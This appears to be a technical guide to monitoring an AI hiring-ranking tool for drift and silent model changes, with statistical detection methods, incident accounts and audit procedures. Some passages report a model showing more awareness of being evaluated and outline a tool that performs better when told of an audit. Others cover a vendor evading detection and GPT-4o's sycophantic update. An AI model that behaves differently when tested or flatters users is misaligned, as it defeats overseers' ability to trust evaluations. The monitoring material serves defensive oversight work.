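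The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance level among all the tests, as an auditor does when checking several groups. Singh reports that the correction greatly reduces false alarms but makes real drift easier to miss. However, the paper's tables show the same false alarm counts with and without it.

### Cumulative-sum charts

A weekly test uses only that week's results, while a cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart adds up evidence from week to week. For the ranking tool, the company can start the sum at zero, then each week add the number of failures and subtract two. Two is halfway between the one failure it expects each week at a 1% rate and the three it expects at 3%. If the sum falls below zero, the company resets it to zero. If the sum reaches a set limit, such as four, the company raises an alarm.

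Suppose the recruiters find three, two, four and three failures in successive weeks. The sum goes to 1, 1, 3 and 4, and the chart raises an alarm. A rule that required five failures in one week would not have raised one.

| Rule | Average time between false alarms at a 1% rate | Average delay if the rate becomes 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Four failures in one week | 1 year | 2.8 weeks |
| Five failures in one week | 5.6 years | 5.5 weeks |
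| CUSUM with a limit of three | 3 years | 3.4 weeks |
| CUSUM with a limit of four | 11 years | 4.4 weeks |

The CUSUM with a limit of four is faster than the five-failure rule and raises fewer false alarms. The four-failure rule is the fastest, but it raises about one false alarm a year. That rate may be acceptable if an investigation takes little work, but it is too high if each alarm leads the employer to switch the tool off and have recruiters read every application.

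Hospital data is messier than the data assumed in these calculations. *KAISEN* (2026) used a CUSUM to watch for unequal treatment of patients who had no insurance or relied on Medicaid, the US public programme for people on low incomes. The chart detected 40 of 48 artificial shifts after an average of about 3,000 patients, but it also raised 27 false alarms. Raising the limit removed the false alarms in one group of patients but slowed detection. The paper recommends no standard limit. Whoever runs the chart has to decide in advance how many false alarms are tolerable, then set the limit using local data from a period without drift.

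### Tests that stay valid however often one looks

A CUSUM will raise a false alarm if it runs for long enough. Other methods can limit the chance that this *ever* happens, for example by giving each successive look at the data a smaller share of the permitted error. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, do this for repeated updates to AI systems that analyse data. Look number *r* gets a share proportional to 1/*r*², and the shares never add up to more than the total permitted error, however many looks there are. If the total for the ranking tool is 5%, the first week gets 3% and the tenth gets 0.03%. The test therefore becomes less sensitive over time. Four failures would raise an alarm in the first week, but by week 52 it would take eight.

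Solozobov describes another family of methods, called anytime-valid tests, which let people check results as often as they like and stop at any time. One simple version works like a bet against the claim that the failure rate is still 1%. The company starts with an imaginary €1. Each time a recruiter checks a case, the company multiplies its stake by 3 if the case is a failure (3% ÷ 1%) and by about 0.98 if it isn't (97% ÷ 99%). If the true rate is 1%, the bet is fair, because 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × (0.97/0.99) = 1. A fair bet has at most a one in 20 chance of ever turning €1 into €20. So the company can check the stake after every case and raise an alarm at €20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

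If the rate is already 3% when the bet starts, the stake reaches €20 after 230 to 310 cases on average, about as fast as the fixed test. If the rate rises only later, the company will already have lost most of its stake. After ten good weeks it typically has about a hundredth of a cent left and needs roughly nine bad weeks to recover. The company could top the stake up to €1 whenever it fell below that, but this would void the lifetime guarantee. A CUSUM does essentially the same when it resets its sum to zero, which is why it reacts faster to late changes and eventually gives a false alarm.

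### Late, missing and altered outcomes

All these tests need the correct answers, so late answers delay the alarm. *What Changed?* (2026) measured this delay in a stream of data. A detector that received the answers promptly took 1,300 cases to find a change in *P*(*y*|*x*). It took 2,300 cases when the answers arrived 1,000 cases late, and 3,300 when they arrived 2,000 cases late. Late answers did not affect the detection of changed inputs.

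Before true outcomes are known, some companies estimate a model's accuracy from its own confidence. If the model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence, they count about 90 as correct. Solozobov points out that this works only while the model's confidence remains accurate, and concept drift tends to make the model overconfident. Another approach is to extrapolate from the outcomes that arrive early, but these may be unusual cases. For example, banks hear quickly about fraud that customers report but may never hear about the rest.

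The recruiters who recheck applications can judge within days whether someone looks qualified. The employer learns much later whether a new employee does well. Even if 90% do, it never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have done better. If the recruiters and the tool share a prejudice, such as too much respect for certain universities, the recruiters will find few failures when they recheck, and the employer will have no job records for the rejected applicants that could reveal the mistake.

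Acting on a system's predictions can also change the outcomes. Suppose a hospital model correctly predicts that half of a group of 100 patients will die without extra care. Doctors respond to the warning and save 20 of them, so 30 die instead of 50. The model now appears to exaggerate the risk. If the hospital retrains it on these records, the model may learn that such patients are fairly safe and stop warning the doctors. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* recommends a silent trial before launch, in which the model makes predictions on live cases but the people treating the patients don't see the predictions. The model then can't affect the outcomes, but patients also don't benefit from its warnings. After launch, the hospital can at least record who received extra care because of a warning.

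### Drift in seven Toronto hospitals

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) studied a model that predicts whether a patient will die in hospital within two weeks. They used the records of 143,049 patients admitted to seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and 2020. They compared the model's outputs over time without using the patients' outcomes, then checked whether each shift had affected performance. Their main measure, AUROC, is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a random patient who dies than to a random patient who survives, so random guessing scores 0.5.

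At one hospital, the number of BNP and D-dimer blood tests changed. The monitor detected both changes, and both worsened the model's performance, especially for some groups of patients. After the BNP change, AUROC fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system. After the D-dimer change, it fell by 0.16 for patients with digestive diseases and 0.11 for those with tumours. By contrast, when two hospitals upgraded their troponin blood test to a more sensitive version, the monitor found no shift. A hospital that reviewed only equipment changes would have missed the two changes that did harm.

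The COVID-19 pandemic produced no detectable shift over the whole period, but a 14-day moving window revealed one in April 2020, during the first wave. Averaging over a long period can hide a brief shift, but a short window contains fewer patients, so its results vary more by chance.

Subasri and colleagues also compared ways of retraining. Updating the model when the monitor detected a shift worked better than updating on a fixed schedule, and the best version used the latest 60 days of data. Longer training made the model lose older patterns and overfit the new data. They report that AUROC during the pandemic was 0.44 higher with updates than without. That figure needs confirmation. Since AUROC can't exceed 1, the model without updates would have scored at most 0.56, close to guessing. The comparison was also simulated on past records, so no doctor acted on the predictions.

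### What the remedies cost

For the ranking tool, most of the cost is recruiters' time, which we assume for illustration to be three minutes per application at €30 an hour.

| Remedy | What it achieves | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Recheck 200 random cases a week instead of 100 | Finds a rise to 3% in half the time, and so prevents about 220 failures | €7,800 a year |
| Recheck 100 extra cases a week from the group | Finds the same rise in the group in 2.4 weeks instead of 48 | €7,800 a year |
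| Check 260 recent applications after an input alarm | Tests whether the drift has done harm | €390 per alarm |
| Interview 50 random applicants a month from below the cut-off | Tests the recruiters' own judgement | €3,000 a month, if two recruiters spend an hour on each |
| Retrain and retest the tool | May repair the fault, or introduce a new one | €12,000 for the test judgements |

The extra recheck of the group is probably the best value. The design record called for an extra sample from the group but didn't specify its size. Sampling 100 cases a week would cut additional failures before detection from about 440 to 22. The interviews are expensive, but they are the only item on the list that could reveal a bias the recruiters share with the tool.

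A company can also vary how many cases it checks. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) describes a method that estimates a model's performance and has people label more cases when the estimate becomes uncertain. In a test on college portraits taken between 1936 and 2013, it was the only method compared that tracked a fall in accuracy between 1966 and 1996. The software company could check more cases after a shift in the applications and fewer in months without one. It would still need a minimum number of random checks every week, because a change in the employer's own standards may not show up in the applications.

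## Detecting changed behaviour in systems built on language models

The ranking tool's failure rate can also rise because the vendor has changed the model behind it. If a new model took the rate from 1% to 3%, recruiters who recheck 100 cases a week would need nearly two and a half weeks to notice. The software company can detect the change within a day by testing the model directly, sometimes for a few dollars a year. Most of these tests show only that something has changed, so the company still has to check whether the change does harm.

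### Why language models are harder to watch

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it gives every possible token a score *z* and turns the scores into probabilities:

*P*(*i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

It then picks a token at random with these probabilities. The temperature, *T*, controls how much the answers vary. When it is near zero, the model almost always picks the top-scoring token. Even then, identical requests can get different answers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) explains that vendors process requests in batches, and that the other requests in a batch slightly alter the scores. Different hardware can alter them too. Getting a different answer to the same request is therefore weak evidence that anyone has changed the model.

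There is often no single correct answer to compare a model's output with. Abou Mrad and colleagues point out that a model answers a medical question with a paragraph, and that more than one paragraph could be correct.

The vendor may also change the service without notice. It might train the model further, edit hidden instructions, or "quantise" the model, which means storing its numbers less precisely to save money. A fault in the vendor's servers can also change the system's behaviour.

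A system can behave differently while its version number stays the same. *AI Agents Under EU Law* describes recruitment agents that screen CVs, rank candidates and draft rejection emails, using other software and adjusting their plans to the results. Such an agent may start to act differently because its memory contains new notes or because someone has edited a page it reads.

### Repeating a fixed set of questions

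The oldest method is to ask the same questions regularly and track the score. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared versions of ChatGPT this way. Chauvin and colleagues point out that this takes thousands of queries. The versions were also labelled as different releases, so the study didn't test whether a supposedly fixed model stayed the same. A later project, DailyBench, tested five models four times a day but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

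Tests with fixed questions detect the loss of the abilities they cover but can miss other changes. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) add in *Model Equality Testing* that these tests usually check only the model's most likely answer, whereas users often get less likely ones.

For the ranking tool, the most useful fixed questions are the saved applications that recruiters have already judged. Running them through the whole tool also tests the prompts, the filters and the program that extracts text.

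### Comparing samples of text

Model equality testing compares two batches of answers without deciding whether any answer is right. Gao and colleagues describe a procedure that the company could follow:

1. Choose 25 prompts, collect ten answers to each, and cut the answers off at 50 tokens. This is the reference batch.
2. Collect a second batch later, with the same prompts and settings.
3. Compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, position by position, and record how often the tokens match.
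4. Calculate the distance between the batches: the average match within the old batch, plus the average match within the new one, minus twice the average match between old and new.
5. Shuffle the answers between the two batches many times and recalculate. If the real distance exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones, conclude that the model has changed.

Suppose two answers from the same batch, old or new, match in 30% of positions on average, but an old answer and a new one match in only 22%. The distance is 0.30 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.22 = 0.16. If the model hadn't changed, all three averages would be about the same and the distance would be close to zero.

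In simulations, a test of this size detected changes such as quantisation a median of 77.4% of the time. It detected every swap between models from different families, but detected some swaps within Meta's Llama family only about three-quarters of the time. This weakness matters because a vendor that updates a model without announcing it will probably choose a closely related one.

Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than $1 each. Eleven gave answers that differed statistically from those of the model Meta had released, some by more than a different model's answers would have. The result doesn't show that the answers were worse.

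*You've Changed* (2025) compares text samples using a standard statistical test. The test detected instructions hidden in a prompt and changes in the mix of models that a service used to produce its answers. The paper suggests that developers could share the cost of monitoring by running joint observatories.

### Tracking token probabilities

Some vendors return the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the answer. These probabilities contain much more information than the answer alone. Chauvin and colleagues sent models the single letter "x", asked for one token back, and recorded the log probabilities. They compared the averages from two periods and used shuffling, as above, to test whether the difference could be due to chance.

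To measure sensitivity, the researchers made 290 slightly altered copies of five small models. They rated each method by the chance that it would give an altered copy a higher alarm score than the original, so guessing scores 0.50. Token probabilities scored 0.92, a set of algebra questions 0.88 and model equality testing 0.67. Many of the changes were much smaller than those Gao and colleagues had tried.

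The researchers also monitored 189 commercial services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes at 29 of the services. They asked some of the vendors about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply, and two said they couldn't share details, although one of these added that it regularly made changes. Without the vendors' confirmation, nobody can be sure that all 37 were real. But each signal was at least 12 standard deviations above its usual level, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

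The method's main limitation is that only 23% of the services reachable through OpenRouter, a gateway to many vendors' models, returned probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that doesn't need them. At a temperature of zero, most prompts produce the same first token every time. For a few "border" prompts, two tokens are so nearly tied that the first token switches between them, and even a tiny change to the model can break the tie.

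The company would find five such prompts, sample each 50 times for reference, and later run each one three more times. If the two tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model gives the same token all three times with a probability of 1/4, and does so on all five prompts with a probability of (1/4)⁵, or about one in 1,000. If a change has broken all five ties, the model always repeats the same token on each prompt. Real ties are less even, and a small change may not break them all. The method still scored 0.90 on a similar set of small changes, while model equality testing scored 0.61 at the same cost.

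The researchers monitored 53 services daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the vendor Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a larger model. A customer who hadn't read the notice would have kept using the old name and received answers from the new model.

The researchers found no border prompts for about a fifth of the 131 services they searched. The border-prompt method also fails when a vendor hides the model's reasoning, because the first token is then invisible. Both methods usually use only the first token, so they can miss a change that just shortens the answers.

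*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest vendor could also cheat by recognising specially built queries and sending them to the original model. A realistic job application is much harder to recognise as a test than a request consisting of the letter "x".

Highly sensitive methods also raise alarms about changes that don't matter. One of the 37 suspected changes was probably superficial, because the displayed tokens changed while the probabilities stayed the same. An alarm from either method is therefore a reason to run the saved applications to check whether the ranking has changed.

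### Grading live cases

The methods described so far use prompts that the tester chose. Grading live output instead tests the tool on real applications and current job descriptions, with whatever is in its memory. Recruiters already do this when they recheck 100 cases a week. A second language model could grade the tool's output for every application at a lower cost per case, though it makes mistakes too.

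The first four costs in the table below come from the two papers by Chauvin and colleagues, who assumed hourly monitoring at the prices they used for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The last cost is based on the same prices, assuming 2,000 input tokens and 100 output tokens per application.

| Method | Queries or cases | Cost a year | Detects | Main blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 algebra questions | 100 an hour | $332 | Loss of a tested ability | Anything the questions don't cover |
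| Model equality testing | 25 an hour | $146 | Most model swaps; many smaller changes | Close relatives of the old model; very small changes |
| Token probabilities | 1 an hour | $0.14 | Very small changes to the model or servers | Services that don't return probabilities; changes after the first token |
| Border prompts | 15 an hour | $2.20 | Very small changes to the model or servers | Hidden reasoning; changes after the first token |
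| Recruiters grade live cases | 100 a week | €7,800 | Failures on real applications | Slow; recruiters' own prejudices |
| A model grades live cases | 40,000 a month | About $3,500 | Failures the grader can recognise | The grader's own errors and drift |

At 25 answers an hour, a border-prompt test finishes within the hour because it needs only 15 answers. The three methods above it in the table need several hours of answers. A batch of 250 for model equality testing takes ten hours, and running one batch a week would cost only about $9 a year.

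### Three incidents

The following accounts come from the companies themselves, which had an interest in how the incidents looked. They are still useful because in them the companies admit that their own tests failed.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The company's tests generally looked good, as did a small user trial. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no test measured flattery, and OpenAI released the update.

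The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, a process that took about 24 hours. OpenAI hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. Its first notice about the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gives ChatGPT's audience as 500 million people a week.

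Anthropic's faults in 2025 lasted longer because they were intermittent. *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that from 5 August, 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to the wrong type of server. A routine change on 29 August increased the misrouting, which affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. Two further faults began on 25 and 26 August. One sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other could make a model miss the most likely next token.

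Users began to complain in early August, but their reports looked like normal variation, and Anthropic didn't open an investigation until late in the month. Its tests had missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic fixed most of the problems between 2 and 12 September, and on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault, it declared the incident over on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025).

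An outside test could easily have missed the first fault too. At a misrouting rate of 0.8%, only about two queries in a batch of 250 would have reached the wrong servers. Anthropic also tended to keep sending a user's queries to the same server, so one tester might have seen the fault repeatedly while another never saw it.

In spring 2026 users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces this to three changes:

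| Change | What the tests showed | Time until reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, from 4 March | Slightly lower intelligence, which Anthropic accepted in exchange for speed | 34 days |
| A bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning, from 26 March | Nothing; it passed code reviews and several kinds of automated test | 15 days |
| An instruction to write shorter answers, from 16 April | Nothing at first; a broader test later found a 3% drop | 4 days |

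The bug affected only sessions that someone had left idle for over an hour, so tests that started new sessions never triggered it. Neither the model nor the service that Anthropic sells to other developers had changed, so sending border prompts to that service would not have revealed the bug.

User feedback was important in all three incidents. This is worrying for the ranking tool because applicants are seldom able to complain, so its owners depend far more on their own tests.

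### When the grader changes

If the software company uses a second model to grade the tool's work, the grader can change too. Abou Mrad and colleagues point out that a vendor's update to the underlying model creates a new grader, even if the product keeps its name.

Suppose the tool's true failure rate is 1% and the grader finds 80% of failures, so the company measures a rate of 0.8%. The vendor then updates the model used by both the tool and the grader. The true failure rate rises to 2%, but the grader now finds only 40% of failures, so the company still measures 0.8%. Meanwhile, the number of qualified people who miss the shortlist has risen from 400 to 800 a month.

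The company can catch this by regularly running the grader on a fixed set of cases that people have already judged. The company has about 30 known failures from the assessment before launch. The old grader would find about 24 of them and the new one about 12. The set also needs applications that the tool ranked correctly, in case the new grader raises more false alarms. Using different vendors for the tool and the grader would make it less likely that one update changes both.

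Overall agreement with people is a poor measure of a grader. If 1% of cases are failures, a grader that approves everything agrees 99% of the time with recruiters who judge every case correctly, but it finds no failures. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a study of children's medicine in which AI graders agreed with doctors on a graded safety scale, but passed 89% to 100% of the answers the doctors considered unsafe when asked to pass or fail each one. Recruiters should therefore check a random sample of the cases the grader approved, without seeing its verdict, because checking only the cases it flags would not reveal the failures it misses.

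### When a system behaves differently in a test

Repeated tests are also less useful if a system can recognise them. The news site Transformer reports that references to being evaluated were much more common in the written reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra than in that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator with early access, concluded that this made its own test results weaker evidence.

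A system's behaviour might also depend on how someone describes a task. A company can check for this with a paired test, changing one feature of the description and keeping the rest of the task the same. A difference in the results then can't be due to one task being harder than the other. The company should repeat the test for each new version, since a clean result for one may not hold for the next.

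The software company could submit 500 applications to the ranking tool twice, once as they arrived and once with a note saying they are part of an audit. Suppose the note moves 25 applicants across the cut-off, and recruiters judge the audit version's ranking better for 20 of them and worse for five. If the note made no difference to ranking quality, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 0.4% of the time. The company would have good evidence that the tool does better when it is told about an audit.

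The result of a paired test wouldn't explain why the tool behaved differently, and the test covers only the clues the tester thought to vary. If the tool detected that both versions were tests, it could do equally well on both and still do worse on real applicants. A secretly drawn sample of live applications avoids that problem.

### What users learn about an update

Recruiters learn with experience how to read a tool's output, for example that a score of 80 usually means a strong candidate. An update can make that knowledge wrong. *Update Opacity* uses its title as the term for cases where even expert users can't tell why a new version gives a different output for the same input.

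The paper describes several causes. Perhaps nobody kept the necessary records, or the user can't get them in time or finds them too technical to use. A doctor in an emergency doesn't have time to read even good release notes.

Users would soon stop reading announcements if they received one for every update. The paper proposes telling each group of users about a change only when it passes a threshold that matters to their work. If an update lowers every score by five points, recruiters need a short notice that 75 now means what 80 used to mean. The auditor needs the full record, including the changes that recruiters were not told about.

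The employer can set such thresholds for the software company by contract, but if the vendor does not disclose a change, the employer or the software company has to detect it before either can tell recruiters.

### A weekly routine for the ranking tool

The software company could combine the methods like this. The costs use the same prices as before, and the alarm levels are illustrative.

| Check | How often | Alarm | Cost a year |
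|---|---|---|---|
| Five border prompts, three times each | Daily | All five ties broken, or several new answers | Less than $1 |
| Model equality test with 250 answers | Weekly | A distance larger than 99.9% of shuffled ones | About $9 |
| 500 saved applications through the whole tool, with the memory it had at launch | Weekly | At least 20 cross the old cut-off score | About $190 |
| 100 live cases rechecked by recruiters | Weekly | Cumulative-sum chart reaches its limit | €7,800 |

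The alarm for the saved applications has to allow for ordinary variation. Suppose the company runs them twice on the same configuration and finds that 2% of them, or ten, cross the cut-off score. If the alarm is set at 20 crossings, chance alone would trigger it about once every six years of weekly tests. If an update made 5% of the applications cross, the first weekly test would have about an 87% chance of detecting it.

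Suppose the vendor replaces the model on a Wednesday and keeps the old name. On Thursday the border prompts give several answers that never appeared in the reference sample. The company runs the 500 saved applications immediately instead of waiting for the weekly test, and 40 cross the cut-off. Because recruiters have already judged the saved applications, the company can run all 3,000 for about $22 and see whether failures have risen.

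If the new model has a failure rate of 3%, a day's delay puts about 26 additional qualified people below the cut-off, compared with the old rate. If the company had relied on the recruiters' recheck, the number would have been about 440.

The automated checks would miss a change in the tool's memory. Suppose recruiters keep leaving notes that praise people who have worked for a competitor, and over four months the tool learns to mark down career changers. The vendor's model is the same, so the border prompts and the equality test don't detect the shift. Rerunning the saved applications doesn't detect it either, because the company runs them with the memory from launch to keep the weekly results comparable.

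For about $190 more a year, the company could run the 500 applications a second time with a copy of the current memory. Any consistent difference between the two runs would come from the notes. The recruiters' weekly recheck covers the current memory, but the recruiters doing it may have written the notes themselves and may see nothing wrong with the new ranking.

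## Carrying out an audit after a trigger

Before launch, the software company and the employer need to agree on what will trigger an audit, who will run it and who can switch off the ranking tool. If they negotiate this only after an alarm, the tool will rank about 1,300 more applications each day until they agree.

### What starts an audit

| Trigger | In the ranking tool, for example | What to check first |
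|---|---|---|
| Declared change | The vendor announces a new model | Whether the original assessment or a change plan covers it |
| Drift or behaviour alarm | The border prompts give new answers | Whether the monitor itself is working |
| Incident or pattern of complaints | Three applicants with the same certificate complain | How the tool ranked others with that certificate |
| New use or population | The employer starts to rank applications for warehouse jobs | Whether the purpose statement allows it |
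| Date | Twelve months have passed since the last audit | What has changed in that time, including staff |

The date matters because the other triggers depend on someone noticing something.

The Council on Criminal Justice's *Appendix H*, part of a 2026 assessment framework from a US policy organisation, is a concrete set of rules. It recommends an annual reassessment for systems it classes as "substantial-risk". It also wants the vendor to return at once for a new, full assessment if any of these things happens:

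- an update changes the system's core functions, how it learns or how it reaches decisions;
- someone applies the system to a new use or population;
- there is evidence of unexpected behaviour, systematic errors or declining performance;
- someone identifies bias, unequal effects or a constitutional problem;
- relevant laws, policies or human rights conditions change.

If the reassessment moves the system into a higher risk class, the stricter requirements apply immediately. If it moves the system into the prohibited class, the agency has to stop using it.

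The last trigger on the list, a change in the law, is easy to forget, but it can make an assessment out of date even if the system and its users stay the same. The rules are weaker on proportion, because they set no thresholds and every trigger leads to a full assessment. On a strict reading, a single odd ranking is "evidence of unexpected behaviour", and an agency that can't afford a full assessment each time may stop recording such results. An agency with a tight budget seems more likely to keep doing quick checks that can be expanded into a larger audit when needed.

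### The audit, step by step

1. *Confirm the trigger.* Someone checks the monitor and then looks at new cases. The cases that set off an alarm usually overstate the problem, because the alarm sounds only when the count happens to be high. After four failures in 100, the true rate may be well below 4%. The check needs a deadline, such as one working day, or it can become a way to put off the audit.
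2. *Decide what the tool does meanwhile.* A named person chooses whether it keeps running, runs with limits or gives way to its fallback.
3. *Fix the scope.* The auditor writes down which requirements, configurations, dates and groups to examine. Vadlamani and colleagues note that an audit may cover only reasonable use of a system, which leaves people to argue about what is reasonable. The software company might call it misuse if recruiters stop searching below the cut-off. The audit should cover it anyway, because it affects applicants whoever is at fault.
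4. *Preserve the evidence.* The company copies the logs, prompts, settings and memory, suspends routine deletion and stops all other changes. This has to happen on the first day. An engineer who helpfully edits the prompt that afternoon may destroy the configuration the auditor needs to examine.
5. *Test.* The auditor measures the affected requirements against the same limits as in the original assessment.
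6. *Grade the findings.* A breach means that the tool fails a requirement now. A weakness means that a control failed without causing a breach, for instance because the alarm went to someone on holiday. An evidence gap means that nobody can tell. Each finding gets an owner and a deadline.
7. *Correct.* Vadlamani and colleagues point out that a running system needs its corrections quickly, which rules out retraining the whole model. The usual choices are an earlier version, a new prompt or a filter. The employer also reconsiders the applicants whom the faulty version has already ranked.
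8. *Verify.* Someone who didn't make the correction tests it on applications the developers haven't seen.
9. *Renew, restrict or withdraw approval.* The person with authority to refuse signs the decision and records the reasons.

The parties also need to settle what happens if nobody signs. *Conformance as a Distribution* proposes approvals that lapse under their own terms, and compares them with a US airworthiness certificate, which stays in force only while the aircraft's maintenance follows the rules. Anyone who kept a system running after its approval expired, or failed to withdraw it after an alarm, would then be breaking a filed commitment, so a court would have less need to ask whether their conduct was reasonable.

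### Choosing between continued use and the fallback

The same paper gives a rule for the second step. Let *p*₁ be the system's failure rate after the fault, *p*f the fallback's failure rate, and *f* the extra cost of the fallback per case, measured as a fraction of the harm from one failure. Switching to the fallback is worthwhile if *f* < *p*₁ − *p*f.

In one simulation of 2,000 tasks, the system's failure rate rose from 2% to 20% halfway through, and the fallback failed 1% of the time. Switching to the fallback after an alarm cut the average number of failures from 220 to 41. Switching also reduced the total loss when each task run on the fallback added a loss equal to 0.15 of a failure. It increased the total loss when the added loss was 0.20, because the break-even point is 0.19, the difference between the system's failure rate after the rise and the fallback's.

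If the ranking tool's failure rate is 3%, the full fallback costs €75 for each failure it prevents, so it is worthwhile if a failure does more than €75 of harm. The employer may think that missing one of several good candidates does it almost no harm, while the applicant may lose out on a job. The parties should therefore agree on a value for this harm at the design stage, before either faces a bill it would want to avoid.

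Nobody knows the failure rate on the first day, so the employer needs an interim measure that does little harm while it investigates. It can let the tool keep ranking applicants but hold back rejection letters for a week. Recruiters can then still reconsider those applicants if the alarm was real, and a false alarm means only that some of them waited an extra week for a rejection.

Recruiters can also take over only part of the tool's work, such as reading the applications just below the cut-off or handling one kind of job where the tool does badly. The cost rule applies less well to unlawful discrimination, which an employer can't justify by showing that the fallback was expensive.

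### Retesting only what the change affects

To avoid repeating the whole assessment after every trigger, the company can keep a list of which parts of the tool each requirement depends on and retest only the requirements linked to the changed part.

Testing each part separately fails when the parts interact. Suppose a new text-extraction program drops an employment date from 3% of files. This looks harmless in the program's own test, because the model can still judge those applications. But the unchanged filter sets aside any application with a missing date, so each month it removes 1,200 applications that it used to let through. If a quarter of those applicants are qualified, up to 300 more qualified people a month miss the shortlist, although both parts passed their own tests.

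Sun and colleagues give an example from drug studies, where an analyst tests whether two products deliver the same amount of a drug. Two tests each had a false-approval rate of about 5%. When an analyst used the second test whenever the first gave no approval, the combined rate rose to 5.87%, slightly above a 5% limit.

Replacing the model can make a system much less reliable. Sun and colleagues cite a hypothesis-testing program that was meant to keep false positives below 10%. When its developers replaced one Claude model with a smaller one, the estimated false positive rate rose from 8.2% to 78%. The prompts and tools around a model often depend on how it behaves, so a model swap should count as a change to every component that interacts with the model.

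Sun and colleagues also describe a case where the shortcut is safe. If a program allows its model to choose only from a fixed set of procedures, a tester can check the worst case by counting the program as wrong whenever *any* of the procedures is wrong. If the program passes, the company can swap the model without a new test, since the new model can choose only from the same set. The ranking tool doesn't meet this condition, because its model scores applications without being limited to a fixed set of procedures.

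Running all 3,000 saved applications through the whole ranking tool after every change is the best protection against interactions. This costs about $22, so there is little reason to skip it, even when a change seems to affect only one part.

### How repeated tests let a bad version pass

A tool with a true failure rate of exactly 2% has about a 4% chance of passing a test that allows 29 failures in 2,000 applications. If the company may retest without limit, the chance of at least one pass in *n* tries is 1 − 0.958ⁿ, which exceeds one half at the 17th try and reaches 64% at the 24th. Luck mainly helps borderline tools, since one with a 3% failure rate would almost never pass a test of this size.

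The auditor can treat the 5% chance of a wrong approval as an allowance and ration it. The table shows how many failures in 2,000 each method would permit:

| Method | First test | Second test, after a fail | Third test, after two fails | Third test, after a fail and a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to 5% each time | 29 | 29 | 29 | 29 |
| Halve each time | 27 | 26 | 24 | 24 |
| Alpha-investing | 27 | 26 | 24 | 28 |

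*Resetting* gives every test the full 5%, so the risk grows with each retest.

*Halving* gives the first test 2.5%, the second 1.25%, and so on. The shares never add up to more than 5%, however many tests the company runs. But good versions also fail more often as the tests continue. By the tenth test the limit is 17 failures, and a tool with a true failure rate of 1% passes only about 30% of the time, compared with 95% at the first test.

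*Alpha-investing* treats the allowance like money. In this example the company starts with 4.75% (0.05 × 0.95) and stakes half of its allowance on each test. If the first version fails, the company loses the stake and has 2.375% left. If the next version passes, the company gains 5%, which brings the total to 7.375% and makes the following test easier to pass. The method limits the expected number of wrong approvals to 5% of the sum of 0.95 and the expected number of all approvals. If every version the company submits is bad, the chance of ever approving one is at most 5%. But a long run of good versions builds up the allowance, which makes it easier for a later bad version to pass.

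*Conformance as a Distribution* simulated 24 successive retests of 400 cases each, with a failure-rate limit of 5%. On average, 70% of the versions had a failure rate of 2%, and the rest were exactly at the limit.

| Method | Sequences with at least one wrong approval | Good versions approved |
|---|---|---|
| Reset | 23% | 94% |
| Halve | 1% | 21% |
| Alpha-investing | 34% | 92% |

Resetting did better than alpha-investing in both columns, but most versions in the simulation were good. An auditor has to worry about a company that keeps submitting bad versions, and resetting offers no protection against that.

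The ranking tool should need only a few retests for each fault, so halving within each audit is probably the best choice. If a fault needs many retests, the company can pay for larger samples to stop good versions from failing. Each new fault gets a new allowance, so risk still accumulates across audits, by at most 5% per audit.

Sun and colleagues tested a schedule that shrinks the allowance more slowly than halving does, leaving six times as much for the tenth test. Using only simulated data, they had a language model propose ten rounds of updates to two AI programs that analyse data, one for drug studies and one for product trials. The target was a false-positive rate of at most 5%. With no checks, the rates reached 9.8% and 18.3%. With a shrinking allowance and new test data each time, they stayed at or below 4.5%. The programs' power to detect real effects was then 82% and 96% of what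 the best valid updates would have achieved.

A company could try to escape any of these schedules by renaming its tool and applying as a newcomer. *Conformance as a Distribution* suggests giving each company a single allowance to divide among its products as it likes. The regulator then has to know which products belong to which company.

### Yearly audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring tools. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an employer that uses a covered tool must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

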